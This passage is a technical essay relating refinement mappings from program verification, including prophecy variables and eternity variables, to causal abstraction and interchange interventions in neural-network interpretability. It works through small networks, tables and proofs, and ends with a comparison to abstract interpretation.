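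Without this condition, a specification could have a state machine that permits every step and put all its restrictions in the liveness requirement. A refinement mapping has to turn steps into steps, and the permitted steps would then reflect none of those restrictions. Lamport and Merz think specifications of systems should be machine closed except in rare cases. Hesselink, whose method doesn't need the condition, encourages people to ignore it whenever that makes a specification clearer.

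A specification has **finite invisible nondeterminism** if, for any finite part of a visible behaviour, its internal variables have only finitely many possible histories, not counting stuttering. A specification violates this condition if it starts with x = 0 and an internal variable y equal to any natural number, because y then has infinitely many possible values at x = 0. Suppose each step of this specification raises x by 1 and lowers y by 1, and no step is possible when y = 0. An implementation can have the same visible behaviours with no internal variable if it raises x by 1 at each step and eventually stops.

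Abadi and Lamport's 1988 prophecy variables can't supply y, because they may take only finitely many values for each state of the implementation. Without this limit, adding a prophecy variable could remove a behaviour. For example, a counter that can run forever might be given a variable that predicts how many steps remain. The prover can label any finite run by working backwards from its end, so the run 0, 1, 2 gets the labels 2, 1, 0. But a run that never ends has no possible labels, since a natural number can't go down forever, and so adding the variable would remove that run. When each state allows only finitely many values, this can't happen, by a result about infinite trees called König's Lemma.

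A specification has **internal continuity** if every behaviour it forbids can be detected from either the visible part of the behaviour, which may be infinite, or some finite portion of the complete behaviour, internal variables included. Abadi and Lamport's counterexample is a counter with an internal yes-or-no variable whose value never changes. The value must be "yes" if the counter eventually stops and "no" if it runs forever, so the specification forbids a counter that runs forever with the value "yes". This violation can't be detected from the visible part, because the counter may run forever with the value "no", or from any finite portion, because the counter might still stop.

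A plain counter that may or may not stop implements this specification, but Abadi and Lamport prove that adding their history and prophecy variables to the counter can't produce a refinement mapping.

Safety properties are always internally continuous, and every visible safety property has a specification with finite invisible nondeterminism. So people who write their specifications properly can always prove the safety part with auxiliary variables and a refinement mapping. The 1988 paper left open whether the same method works for an arbitrary liveness requirement.

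### Relations instead of functions

A refinement mapping assigns exactly one specification state to each implementation state. A *simulation* can relate one implementation state to several specification states. For A and B, the prover can relate each state of A to every state of B that gives the visible variables the same values and whose sequence has num elements that add up to sum. The state num = 2, sum = 1 is then related to both ⟨3, −2⟩ and ⟨0, 1⟩, and the prover doesn't have to choose between them.

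That relation is a *forward simulation*, which works from the start of a run towards the future:

- Every starting state of the implementation has a partner among the starting states of the specification.
- If x and y are partners and the implementation can step from x to x′, the specification can step from y to some partner of x′.

Every refinement mapping is also a forward simulation, and adding a history variable gives rise to one. A *backward simulation* corresponds to a prophecy variable and works from the future towards the start:

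- All partners of a starting state of the implementation are starting states of the specification.
- If x′ and y′ are partners and the implementation can step from x to x′, some partner of x in the specification can step to y′.
- In every behaviour of the implementation, infinitely many states have at least one partner and only finitely many.

Both kinds also need a condition on liveness. Backward simulations and prophecy variables both have a finiteness requirement because they rely on König's Lemma.

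In Hesselink's smallest example, system K goes from state 4 to state 2, and then to 0 or 1. System L branches earlier, going either from 4 to 2 and then to 0, or from 4 to 3 and then to 1. If only 0 and 1 are visible, each system implements the other. No function from K's states to L's states is a refinement mapping, because it would have to send K's state 2 to both 2 and 3. A relation can pair each state of K with the same state of L, and also pair K's state 2 with L's state 3. This relation is not a forward simulation, because K can move from 2 to 0 while L is in state 3, from which it can reach only 1. It is a backward simulation, because L can be traced back from K's final state. If K ends in 1, L came through 3, and if K ends in 0, L came through 2. In both cases L started in 4.

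By 1986 other researchers had proved that forward and backward simulations together are enough for programs that terminate. Hesselink notes that their paper and Abadi and Lamport's don't cite each other, and that the two bibliographies have no entries in common.

### Choosing once, before the start

Limiting predictions to finitely many values is awkward for systems that run indefinitely. For example, a prophecy variable might have to predict the serial number of a database transaction. Limiting the number of transactions would make the proof easier but the specification wrong.

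Hesselink's solution is the *eternity variable*, whose value is chosen before the run starts and never changes. The prover writes a constraint linking this value to the states and discards any run in which the value violates it. The prover must also show that, for every behaviour of the original system, at least one value satisfies the constraint throughout.

In one of his examples, a variable j counts up from 0 and falls back to 0 infinitely often, from a different number each time if it likes. The specification also has a variable z, which has to hold the number at which j will next fall back. If j goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 0, then z has to be 3 during the first climb and 1 during the second. The eternity variable m is an infinite list of all these turning points, starting in this case with 3 and 1. History variables count the falls so far and record where they happened, and the constraint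 is that m agrees with the record. If n is the number of falls so far, the mapping is

z ← 0 if j = 0, and m[n] otherwise

with the list numbered from 0. Every behaviour has a suitable list, because j keeps falling back.

Hesselink uses eternity variables to prove a completeness theorem that requires only *preservation of quiescence* instead of the three conditions. Preservation of quiescence means that whenever the implementation may stop for good, the specification may stop too. A few weeks before presenting an earlier version at a conference in 2002, he discovered that he needed this condition. The proceedings had already been printed with an incorrect theorem.

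Lamport and Merz use essentially the same device in their later paper and call it a *prophecy constant*. For the specification with the hidden y, the constant is a number n that x never exceeds. Such a number exists for every behaviour of the implementation because x eventually stops. The mapping is y ← n − x, so there is a separate mapping for each n. If x stops at 3, both n = 3 and n = 5 work, because the specification may stop before y reaches 0. For the counter with the hidden yes-or-no variable, the constant predicts whether the run will ever stop.

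They prove a completeness theorem that drops all three conditions of the 1988 theorem, provided that the language for writing specifications and proofs is expressive enough. Adding a stuttering variable that keeps changing forever also removes the need for preservation of quiescence. But they acknowledge that the theorem helps little in practice. In their proof, the constant predicts the implementation's entire behaviour, and the mapping looks up the matching state in a behaviour of the specification. Writing down that mapping requires matching up whole behaviours first, which refinement mappings are supposed to avoid. The states would also be too complex for a model checker to handle.

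The more useful change is a new kind of prophecy variable that predicts the next step, as in the undo example. The 1988 version worked like a history variable running backwards in time, and Lamport and Merz report that they never managed to define one for a realistic example. The new kind can predict any of infinitely many values, and it can make a new prediction whenever an old one comes true.

Lamport and Merz verify an algorithm in which a reader tries to copy a whole set of memory registers while other processes write to them. The reader reads the registers repeatedly until two passes in a row give the same result. Whether a write comes before or after the copy can depend on writes that haven't started yet. Lamport and Merz therefore first prove that the algorithm implements an equivalent specification, which lists every state the memory has been in since the reader began and lets the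 reader return any of them. This proof needs only a history variable. They then add a prophecy variable that predicts which entry in the list the reader will return, and a stuttering variable that adds a step when that entry appears, so that the mapped reader can make its copy then.

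## Causal abstraction as agreement under interventions

A refinement mapping translates states, and a proof that it is correct covers only the steps that a system takes on its own. A causal model must also predict what happens when someone intervenes on the system, so causal abstraction uses two maps, one for states and one for interventions.

### From cholesterol to neurons

Doctors once thought that total blood cholesterol affected the risk of heart disease, but raising the total led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) trace the conflict to a bad choice of variable. Blood contains two types of cholesterol, LDL, which researchers now consider harmful, and HDL, which they consider protective. A diet can raise the total by raising either one.

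Suppose, as an invented example, that risk is LDL minus HDL. Setting LDL to 130 and HDL to 50 gives a total of 180 and a risk of 80. Setting them to 100 and 80 gives the same total but a risk of 20. A model that contains only the total and the risk represents both cases as one intervention, setting the total to 180, and no single risk value is correct for both.

To exclude such cases, Rubenstein and colleagues define when one causal model is an *exact transformation* of another. The definition requires a map between the models' variables and a map between their interventions under which the two models' predictions always agree. The models include random noise, so each prediction is a probability distribution.

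In 2019 Beckers and Halpern made the definition stricter, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) restates their changes. First, the map between variable settings determines which interventions correspond, so nobody can choose the map between interventions separately to make the models fit. *Strong* abstraction then requires the models to match under every intervention on the simple model, not just selected ones. *Constructive* abstraction also requires each variable in the simple model to have its own group of variables in the detailed one. The 2021 paper uses constructive abstraction because the groups can be sets of neurons.

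In 2025, Geiger and colleagues return to the broader notion of exact transformation and treat constructive abstraction as a special case. They leave out probability, since a neural network always gives the same output for the same input.

### The two maps

A *total setting* gives a value to every variable in a causal model, much as a state does in verification. Solve(M) is the total setting that satisfies all the equations of a model M. There is exactly one such setting if no variable depends on itself, directly or through others. M_I is the model M after an intervention I.

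The map τ (tau) translates total settings of a detailed model M into total settings of a simple model M\*. The map ω (omega) translates interventions on M into interventions on M\*. M\* is an exact transformation of M under τ and ω if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M\*_ω(I))

The two sides are the two routes around the commuting square, now starting from an intervention.

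The small network that finds the larger of two numbers satisfies this equation with the simple description in terms of a difference D and a sum S. On the input 3 and 5, with Y1 set to 12 and Y2 to 0, its total setting is

(X1, X2, Y1, Y2, Y3, Z) = (3, 5, 12, 0, 8, 10)

which τ translates into

(X1, X2, D, S, Z) = (3, 5, 12, 8, 10)

Setting D to 12 and running the simple model on 3 and 5 gives the same five values. The equation compares every variable, whereas the accuracy scores researchers usually report compare only the outputs.

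Both maps may be partial, so some settings and interventions of the detailed model may have no translation. But they must be surjective, meaning that each setting and each intervention of the simple model has at least one counterpart in the detailed model. Otherwise, the simple model could predict the effects of interventions that nobody can carry out.

ω must also preserve the order of interventions. In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, someone can remove one light bulb from a room and then another. Removing both extends removing the first, because it sets the same variable to the same value and sets one more. If one intervention extends another in the detailed model, its translation must extend the other's translation, so people can also reason about the simple model one intervention at a time.

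Like refinements, exact transformations can be chained through intermediate models.

Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions that do more than set variables to constants. Suppose two neurons hold the sum and the difference of two quantities a and b. If a is 5 and b is 3, the neurons hold 8 and 2. To change a to 7 and leave b alone, a researcher has to set them to 10 and 4. If b were 1, the right values would be 8 and 6. The intervention "set a to 7" therefore depends on what the neurons would otherwise have computed.

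Interventions like this can still act as if a and b were separate variables. Setting a and then b has the same effect as setting b and then a, and setting a twice has the same effect as setting it once to the second value. Geiger and colleagues prove that a collection of interventions behaves like ordinary ones on some set of variables exactly when it has these two properties. An intervention that flips a variable between 0 and 1 lacks the second property, since flipping twice restores the original value.

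### Groups of neurons

An *alignment* between a low-level model and a high-level model has two parts:

- A partition of the low-level variables into groups that don't overlap, called cells. Each high-level variable gets one nonempty cell, and a further cell, which may be empty, holds the variables to ignore.
- For each high-level variable, a function from the values of its cell to the values of that variable. The function may be partial, but it must reach every value.

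The alignment determines both τ and ω. The map τ translates a setting by applying each function to its cell, and ω translates an intervention by doing the same for the cells it sets. In the small network, the cell for D contains Y1 and Y2, and its function adds them. An intervention on Y1 alone has no translation because it sets only part of the cell.

The high-level model is a *constructive abstraction* of the low-level one under an alignment if it is an exact transformation under the resulting τ and ω. The neurons that hold a and b in mixed form don't fit this definition directly, because both quantities would have to be aligned with the same two neurons. Researchers first have to express the network in other variables, for example by rotating its activations.

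A researcher usually doesn't know in advance what a group of activations means. An *interchange intervention* avoids this problem by running the network on a *base* input with chosen neurons set to the values they have on a *source* input. The intervention on the small network was of this kind, with 3 and 5 as the base and 13 and 1 as the source. An interchange intervention can also use several sources, each for a different group of neurons.

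The researcher only has to choose the cells and say what the inputs and outputs mean. Ordinary runs determine the remaining functions. A cell's activations on an input stand for the value that the high-level variable takes on that input. Activations that no input produces have no meaning under this construction.

The construction fails if two inputs produce the same activations in a cell but different values of the high-level variable. In that case the high-level model is not an abstraction of the network with that choice of cells.

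### Are two pairs alike?

Geiger and colleagues apply the definitions to a task called *hierarchical equality*. The input is a row of four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise it is False.

A simple algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables. Y1 is True if the first pair matches, and Y2 is True if the second pair matches. The output Z is True if Y1 and Y2 have the same value.

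For the base input (square, square, triangle, pentagon), Y1 is True and Y2 is False, so the answer is False. For the source input (triangle, square, square, square), Y1 is False and Y2 is True, so the answer is also False. If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes Y2 from the source, both variables are True and the answer becomes True.

For the algorithm to be an abstraction of a network, the network has to do the same. The researcher runs the network on the source, copies the activations of the neurons aligned with Y2, and writes them over those neurons' activations in the base run. The network must then output True, although its input still ends with a triangle and a pentagon. Both ordinary runs gave False, so the network can't get this right by repeating either output.

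Geiger and colleagues construct a network by hand that passes this test. It represents each shape by two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. For a pair of shapes (a1, a2) and (b1, b2), four neurons compute

ReLU(a1 − b1), ReLU(a2 − b2), ReLU(b1 − a1), ReLU(b2 − a2)

Let P be the total of the four neurons for the first pair, and Q the total of the four for the second pair. A total is zero if the shapes match. Otherwise it is 1.304 for a triangle and a pentagon, 1.581 for a square and a pentagon, and 1.617 for a square and a triangle. The rest of the network computes two outputs. The second is always 0, and the first is

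|P − Q| − (1 − ε)(P + Q)

where ε is a small positive number. The paper labels the first output "True" and takes the answer to be True when that output is the larger. But the first output is positive only when exactly one pair matches, which is when the answer should be False. The labels need to be the other way round, with a tie counting as True. With that correction and ε = 0.1, the weights give these results, which are not in the paper:

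| Run | P | Q | First output | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0 | 1.304 | 0.130 | False |
| Source | 1.617 | 0 | 0.162 | False |
| Base, with the second pair's neurons from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
| Base, with the first pair's neurons from the source | 1.617 | 1.304 | −2.316 | True |

In the third row, the second pair's neurons change from (0.670, 0.634, 0, 0) to four zeros. The last row is also correct, because it sets Y1 to False while Y2 is still False.

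There are 81 possible inputs. An interchange intervention on both groups of neurons uses one base input and two source inputs, so there are 81³ = 531,441 such interventions. Geiger and colleagues supply code that checks them, but a short argument also covers them all. The network's answer depends only on P and Q, and each can be only 0, 1.304, 1.581 or 1.617. If both are zero, the first output is 0. If only one is zero, the first output is a tenth of the other, so it is positive. If neither is zero, |P − Q| is at most 0.313 and 0.9 × (P + Q) is at least 2.347, so the first output is negative. In every case, the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

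Outside these interventions, the agreement can fail. Suppose an intervention sets the second pair's neurons so that Q is 0.01, which no input produces. If the first pair matches, P is 0 and the first output is 0.001, so the network answers False, as if the second pair didn't match. If the first pair is a triangle and a square, the first output is about 0.143 and the answer is again False, which is right only if the second pair does match. Neither True nor False is a correct translation of Q = 0.01, so the alignment has to leave it untranslated.

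### Ignoring, grouping and blurring

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of three operations.

*Marginalisation* ignores some of the variables and connects the variables before them directly to the ones after them. In the network that computes the larger of two numbers, ignoring Y3 changes the output's mechanism from ½ (Y1 + Y2 + Y3) to ½ (Y1 + Y2 + X1 + X2).

*Variable merge* turns each cell into a single variable. Y1 and Y2 become one variable whose value is a pair of numbers, such as (0, 2).

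*Value merge* treats several values of a variable as one. If the researcher only cares about the absolute difference between the inputs, (0, 2) and (2, 0) both become 2.

To get from the handcrafted network to the algorithm for hierarchical equality, the researcher ignores the layer between the eight neurons and the outputs, merges the eight neurons into two groups of four, and then merges each group's values, so that four zeros become True and every other set of activations that an input can produce becomes False.

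Value merge also has a counterpart in the philosophy of causation. In Stephen Yablo's example, a trainer teaches a bird to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. "Red" is a better description of the cause because it ignores a difference that doesn't affect the pecking.

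The theorem about the three operations concerns alignments and doesn't guarantee that a suitable high-level model exists. In the cholesterol example, merging LDL and HDL into a pair of numbers causes no problems. The problem arises at the value merge, which maps both (130, 50) and (100, 80) to 180 even though the two pairs affect the risk differently.

The operations also apply to models with infinitely many variables. Geiger and colleagues use the example of bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. For the list 3, 2, 1, the first pass gives 2, 1, 3, the second gives 1, 2, 3, and later passes leave the list unchanged.

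The detailed model of the sorting algorithm has variables for every comparison, every item being moved and every position in the list after each pass. Marginalisation removes the variables for comparisons and moving items. Variable merge then combines all later values of a position into one infinite sequence, which for the first position is 2, 1, 1, 1, ... Value merge replaces this sequence with the value it settles on, 1. The remaining model maps an unsorted list directly to a sorted one.

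### A proof for an adding network

Researchers usually test causal abstractions by experiment, but they can also prove that an abstraction is exact. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* does this for a network that adds three digits.

The algorithm takes digits x, y and z. It computes S1 = x + y, copies z into a variable w, and outputs S2 = S1 + w. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. If we replace S1 with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6, which is 9, the output becomes 12.

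The network represents each digit by ten numbers, with a 1 in the position for that digit and 0s elsewhere. Three middle neurons compute H1 = x + y, H2 = z and H3 = x + y, and the output neuron O computes H1 + H2. H3 has no effect on the output.

The alignment pairs S1 with H1, w with H2 and S2 with O, and ignores H3. (The paper lists H3 as the cell for S2 as well, but this must be a misprint, since the proof goes on to use O.) The proof covers all interventions that set the three digits and, optionally, any of the other variables of the algorithm. It has three parts:

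1. Every total setting of the algorithm is the translation of some total setting of the network. To find one, encode the digits, copy S1 into H1, w into H2 and S2 into O, and give H3 any value.
2. Every intervention in the collection is the translation of some intervention on the network, by the same method.
3. After any of these interventions, the network's total setting translates into the algorithm's total setting.

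We prove the third part by following the calculation from the inputs to the output. The digits match because the intervention sets them. If the intervention sets S1, it sets H1 to the same number, and otherwise both are x + y. Similarly, w and H2 match. The outputs match too, because either the intervention sets both to the same number or each is the sum of two values that already match.

The collection contains 1,000 × 20 × 11 × 29 = 6,380,000 interventions on the algorithm, a count that is not in the paper. There are 1,000 choices of digits, and S1, w and S2 can each be left alone or set to one of 19, 10 and 28 values, respectively. The proof covers every intervention without running the network.

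Setting several variables at once matters here. The paper's informal account of the same example tests S1 and w separately and concludes that no other interventions remain. In general, this isn't enough. Suppose that a different system computes H1 = x + y and H2 = z, but outputs

H1 + H2 + (H1 − x − y)(H2 − z)

The product is zero on an ordinary run and stays zero when only H1 or only H2 changes, so the separate tests of H1 and H2 both succeed. But if the base input is 1, 2 and 3, and both H1 and H2 come from a run on 4, 5 and 6, the output is 9 + 6 + 6 × 3 = 33 instead of 15. The formal proof avoids this mistake because its set of interventions includes those that change S1 and w together.

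The paper also describes a network that computes S1 and w but does not use them to produce its output. Its three middle neurons compute x + y, x + y + z and z, and the output copies the second one. The first and third neurons therefore always equal S1 and w. But replacing the first neuron's value with 9 in a run on 1, 2 and 3 leaves the output at 6, whereas setting S1 to 9 in the algorithm gives 12. The algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of this network if S1 corresponds to the first neuron.

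Nobody designed a trained network's weights to match an algorithm, so a proof like the one for the adding network is harder to find. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* shows that exhaustive experiments would be enough. If an algorithm has one intermediate variable and the interchange intervention gives the right answer for every pair of base and source inputs, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network on those inputs. In the paper's experiments on a trained language model, even a sample of 1,000 inputs required a million pairs, and some of the interventions gave the wrong answer.

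## Whether a refinement mapping is also a causal abstraction

A refinement mapping can be correct and still fail as a causal abstraction, as in the network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. An exact causal abstraction does imply that the network's outputs are right, but only if its maps cover every input. The arguments and calculations without a named source do not come from any paper.

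### Proving that the network compares and selects

Take "compare, then select" as the specification. Its visible variables are the inputs X1 and X2 and the output Z, which is blank until the end. It has one internal variable, a bit b, which is also blank at first. Two steps are possible:

- **Compare:** b becomes "yes" if X1 ≥ X2 and "no" otherwise.
- **Select:** Z becomes X1 if b is "yes" and X2 if b is "no".

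The network also takes two steps. It computes the three middle neurons and then the output, Z = ½ (Y1 + Y2 + Y3). The mapping leaves b blank until the middle neurons have values, and then sets

b ← yes if Y2 = 0, and no otherwise

The network's first step matches Compare, because Y2 = ReLU(X2 − X1) is 0 exactly when X1 is at least X2. To match the second step with Select, the prover needs the invariant that the middle neurons, once set, hold the values that the current inputs produce. If Y2 is 0, then Y1 is X1 − X2 and Y3 is X1 + X2, so the output is X1. If Y2 is positive, then Y1 is 0 and the output is X2. The network therefore implements the specification for every pair of positive numbers.

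### The same mapping under intervention

Now run the network on 3 and 1, but give Y1 and Y2 the values they take on the inputs 1 and 6.

| Run | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Network's output | b | Output of "compare, then select" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | yes | 3 |
| 1 and 6 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 6 | no | 6 |
| 3 and 1, with Y1 and Y2 from 1 and 6 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | no | 1 |

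In the last row, the algorithm has the bit "no" and the inputs 3 and 1, so it selects 1. The network outputs 4.5, which is neither input.

The network and the algorithm disagree after almost every intervention. If the base input is (a1, a2) and the source input is (s1, s2), the network outputs ½ (|s1 − s2| + a1 + a2), while the algorithm outputs a1 if s1 ≥ s2 and a2 otherwise. These are equal exactly when s1 − s2 = a1 − a2, which means the intervention inserts the values Y1 and Y2 already had and so changes nothing. For whole numbers from 1 to 10, that happens for 670 of the 10,000 pairs of base and source, or 6.7 percent, although the network and the algorithm agree on all 100 ordinary runs.

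The earlier description, with a difference D = Y1 + Y2 and a sum S = Y3, agrees with the network on all 10,000 inputs. It has the same input-output behavior as "compare, then select", and the network can be proved to refine both, but interventions distinguish them.

The refinement proof is still correct, because it shows only that Select matches the output step when the invariant holds, and the intervention breaks the invariant. In the last row of the table, Y2 is 5, although the inputs 3 and 1 would make it 0. The averaging system B had the same kind of bad state, with 5 as the pending input and ⟨3⟩ as the recorded sequence. A verifier can dismiss such states because the system never enters them, but an interpretability researcher puts the network into them on purpose.

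Every interchange intervention that changes these neurons produces an unreachable state. The inputs are part of the state and determine Y1 and Y2, so no run contains the original inputs together with the changed neurons. A refinement proof that relies on the invariant therefore gives no information about what such an intervention will do.

The mapping didn't have to depend on the neurons. Since the inputs are still in the state, the prover could have defined b as "yes if X1 ≥ X2" without using Y2. The proof would still work, because b only helps to describe how the visible variables change. A constructive abstraction rules this out. Its cells can't overlap and the inputs already have their own cells, so b has to correspond to something else in the network.

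### When a refinement mapping survives

Some refinement mappings carry over to interventions. If we replace B's recorded sequence with ⟨10⟩ after the inputs 3 and −2, with no input pending, the mapping to A gives a count of 1 and a total of 10. If 5 arrives next, A and B both output 7.5, the average of 10 and 5. But if we replace the sequence with ⟨3⟩ while 5 is pending, B outputs 3 and A outputs 5.

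Whether a refinement mapping is also a causal abstraction depends on whether the step condition RM2 needs the invariant. Suppose that both systems are deterministic, that an intervention on the implementation translates to putting the specification in the mapped state, and that RM2 holds in every state that interventions can lead to, including states that are unreachable without intervention. Then the two systems are in corresponding states just after the intervention and, by the usual induction over steps, stay in corresponding states.

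This explains why D and S work. The output step computes ½ (Y1 + Y2 + Y3), which equals ½ (D + S) whatever values the three neurons have, so it needs no invariant. For the bit, the output step is correct only if Y1, Y2 and Y3 are consistent with the inputs. To get a causal claim from a refinement proof, one could start by deleting the invariant and checking which steps are still valid.

### Is it fair to test unreachable states?

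One could object that 4.5 is an artefact. The network never has Y1 = 0, Y2 = 5 and Y3 = 4 without an intervention, so its behaviour with those values may be irrelevant to how it normally finds the larger number.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying the values of single neurons between runs can easily produce activations that no input produces. For example, suppose that the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first neuron's value at the disc's rightmost point with the second neuron's value at its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that, in general, the only shapes that avoid the problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on trained networks. With each method,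 the activations after intervention were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

The bit still fails if we exclude unnatural activations. Suppose we run the network on 3 and 1 again, this time with Y1 and Y2 taken from the inputs 1 and 2. The middle neurons are then 0, 1 and 4, exactly as they would be for the inputs 1.5 and 2.5, so the network outputs 2.5. The algorithm selects 1, because it takes its answer from the original inputs, 3 and 1, whereas the network computes its output from the middle neurons alone.

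Grant and colleagues also distinguish harmless changes to a network's activations from pernicious ones. A change v to a layer's activations h is harmless to the next weight matrix W if W(h + v) = Wh. A pernicious change activates normally unused pathways, and may even make the network's output agree with a false hypothesis. They stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested.

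Suppose the little network is given 3 and 1, and we change its middle neurons from (2, 0, 4) to (1, 1, 4). No input makes both Y1 and Y2 positive, but the output neuron adds the three values and halves the total, so the output is still 3. The claim about D and S holds under this change, since D is still 2. The claim about the bit fails because Y2 is no longer 0, so b becomes "no" and the algorithm selects 1 while the network outputs 3.

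### The example as published

Geiger and colleagues derive the one-bit model by marginalising, merging variables and merging values. They state that each model is a constructive abstraction of the one before it, and that the last is a constructive abstraction of the network.

The first two steps are fine, since the model they lead to matches the network whatever values someone gives to Y1 and Y2.

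The third step has two problems. The smaller one is that the paper defines the bit by the test Y1 ≥ 0, which every output of a ReLU passes. On the inputs 1 and 6, the map therefore gives "yes" while the model computes "no", so the two disagree on an ordinary run. This looks like a slip, because the accompanying text says that the bit should be 0 when X1 is less than X2. The test Y2 = 0 does what the text describes. (Y1 > 0 almost works, but gives the wrong bit when the inputs are equal.)

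This correction does not fix the larger problem. The paper's definition of constructive abstraction covers every intervention that sets a whole cell to values the map can translate. Setting Y1 to 0 and Y2 to 5 is such an intervention. After it, the output is 4.5 in the network's translated setting but 1 in the model's.

Changing the model's output rule wouldn't help either. On the inputs 3 and 1, setting Y1 and Y2 to 0 and 5 gives 4.5, and setting them to 0 and 2 gives 3. Both settings translate to "no", so a rule that uses only the inputs and the bit would need to give two different outputs for the same values. Total cholesterol fails for the same reason, and only a variable that keeps more detail would fix the problem.

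The problem with this example doesn't affect the paper's theorem about the three operations. The one-bit model is still an exact transformation of the network, in the paper's broader sense, if the only interventions are choices of input. The refinement proof establishes roughly this weaker claim.

### From causal abstraction to refinement

Conversely, suppose that a simple model is a constructive abstraction of a network and that every map in the alignment is total, meaning defined for all values. Choosing an input is an intervention that sets the input variables, so the abstraction covers every choice of input. For each input, the translated run of the network equals the model's run on the translated input, and in particular the outputs match. If we treat a whole run as one step from inputs to output, the alignment is therefore a refinement mapping and the network implements the model.

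This assumes that the outputs mean the same thing in both systems. Lamport and Merz's refinement mappings leave external variables unchanged. An alignment may translate them, and it can map several network outputs to one model output. That is reasonable when two output neurons stand for True or False. But an alignment that mapped every output to the single value "a number" would match a useless model.

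The argument fails if the maps can be partial. Beckers and Halpern required total maps, and Geiger and colleagues relaxed this for flexibility. Suppose the network can receive any real numbers but the input map is defined only for positive ones. The model with D and S, where S is X1 + X2, is then still an exact abstraction. Yet on −3 and −5 the network outputs 1, while the model would output −3. The abstraction doesn't cover this error because the input map is undefined for negative numbers.

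Gaps elsewhere in the maps are less serious. If a covered input leads to a setting with no translation, the paper replaces it with a special undefined value. The model never produces that value, so the comparison correctly fails. Errors can go undetected only where the interventions themselves have no translation.

A refinement proof can also leave out negative inputs. But RM1 applies to every starting state of the implementation, so the prover has to write the restriction into the implementation's description, where a reader can see it. In a causal abstraction, the only sign of the restriction may be that one of the maps is undefined for negative inputs.

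### Allowing more than the system does

A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program does, but causal abstraction requires the two to have the same behaviours. For example, our network always outputs the larger of its two inputs, so it refines a specification that accepts any output at least as large as both. That specification is not a causal abstraction of the network, because it also allows outputs the network never produces.

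When the high-level model is an ordinary algorithm, the two requirements give the same result for outputs, because each input has only one permitted answer. They can differ for causal models with loops, which can have several solutions. Geiger and colleagues use one such model to illustrate interventions. In it, X is 6 if Y is True and 0 otherwise, and Y is True if X is greater than 5. Both (6, True) and (0, False) satisfy these equations. Replacing the rule for X with the constant 0 leaves only (0, False). The original model, treated as a specification, permits this solution, so the modified model implements the original. But the original is not an exact transformation of the modified model under the identity map, because their sets of solutions differ.

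A causal model has to predict exactly what a particular network does, so it can't serve as a loose requirement that many different networks would satisfy.

### Is abstract interpretation a special case?

Abstract interpretation replaces values with coarse descriptions such as "positive" or "between 2 and 4". The abstraction function α maps a set of concrete values to the most precise description that covers it, and the concretisation function γ maps a description to the set of all values that fit it. The two functions form a *Galois connection*, which means that for any set of values C and description d, α(C) is at least as precise as d exactly when every member of C is in γ(d).

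Geiger and colleagues call this a special case of causal abstraction, namely a constructive abstraction in which each high-level variable corresponds to a single low-level variable and the models have no loops. They identify α with τ and γ with the inverse of τ, and say that the commuting square makes the abstract operations consistent with the concrete ones.

Abstract interpretation usually uses a weaker standard of consistency than the one that square sets. An abstract operation is *sound* if its result covers everything the program can do, even if it also covers things the program can't. It is *complete* if running and then abstracting gives the same description as abstracting and then running. *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* illustrates the difference with an analysis that keeps only the signs of numbers. Adding −1 and 1 gives 0, whose sign is "zero". But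 the sum of a negative and a positive number can have any sign, so the analysis gives "unknown". Addition on signs is therefore sound but not complete, while squaring is complete.

The causal square is an equation, so it corresponds to completeness. The sign analysis of addition doesn't satisfy it, and neither does any other analysis that is sound but loses precision. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) describes completeness as a rare, ideal case. Abstract interpretation is therefore a special case of causal abstraction only when it is complete. Soundness is much closer to refinement, since both require the description to allow whatever the system does.

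*Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) states that soundness rules out false negatives, so if the analysis finds no violation, there is none. It adds that completeness also rules out false alarms.

The maximum network produces a false alarm. Let X1 be anywhere from 1 to 3 and X2 anywhere from 2 to 4, and compute a range for each neuron in turn:

| Variable | Range from the analysis |
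| --- | --- |
| Y1 | 0 to 1 |
| Y2 | 0 to 3 |
| Y3 | 3 to 7 |
| Z | 1.5 to 5.5 |

The larger of the two numbers lies between 2 and 4. The analysis is sound, but it can't confirm that the output stays below 5, because it keeps a separate range for each neuron. It therefore loses the invariant that Y1 and Y2 are never both positive and that their values are tied to Y3.

For this reason, the analysis covers interventions that the refinement proof does not. If Y1 takes its value from the input (3, 2), Y2 from (1, 4) and Y3 from (3, 4), the output is ½ (1 + 3 + 7) = 5.5, the top of the range. If Y1 and Y2 take their values from (2, 2) and Y3 from (1, 2), the output is 1.5, the bottom. The range is too wide for ordinary runs, but it is exact if someone can take each neuron's value from a different input in the region. The alarm about outputs above 5 is therefore false for ordinary runs but correct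 when these interventions are allowed.

The precision also depends on how the program computes its answer. For the program "if X1 ≥ X2 then X1, else X2", a range analysis that uses the condition to narrow the ranges in each branch gives 2 to 3 for the first branch and 2 to 4 for the second. The combined result is 2 to 4, which is exact. Carpenter and Giacobazzi cite earlier work for the point that the quality of an abstract interpretation depends on how the code is written. An abstract interpreter, like an intervention, can distinguish two programs that compute the same function.

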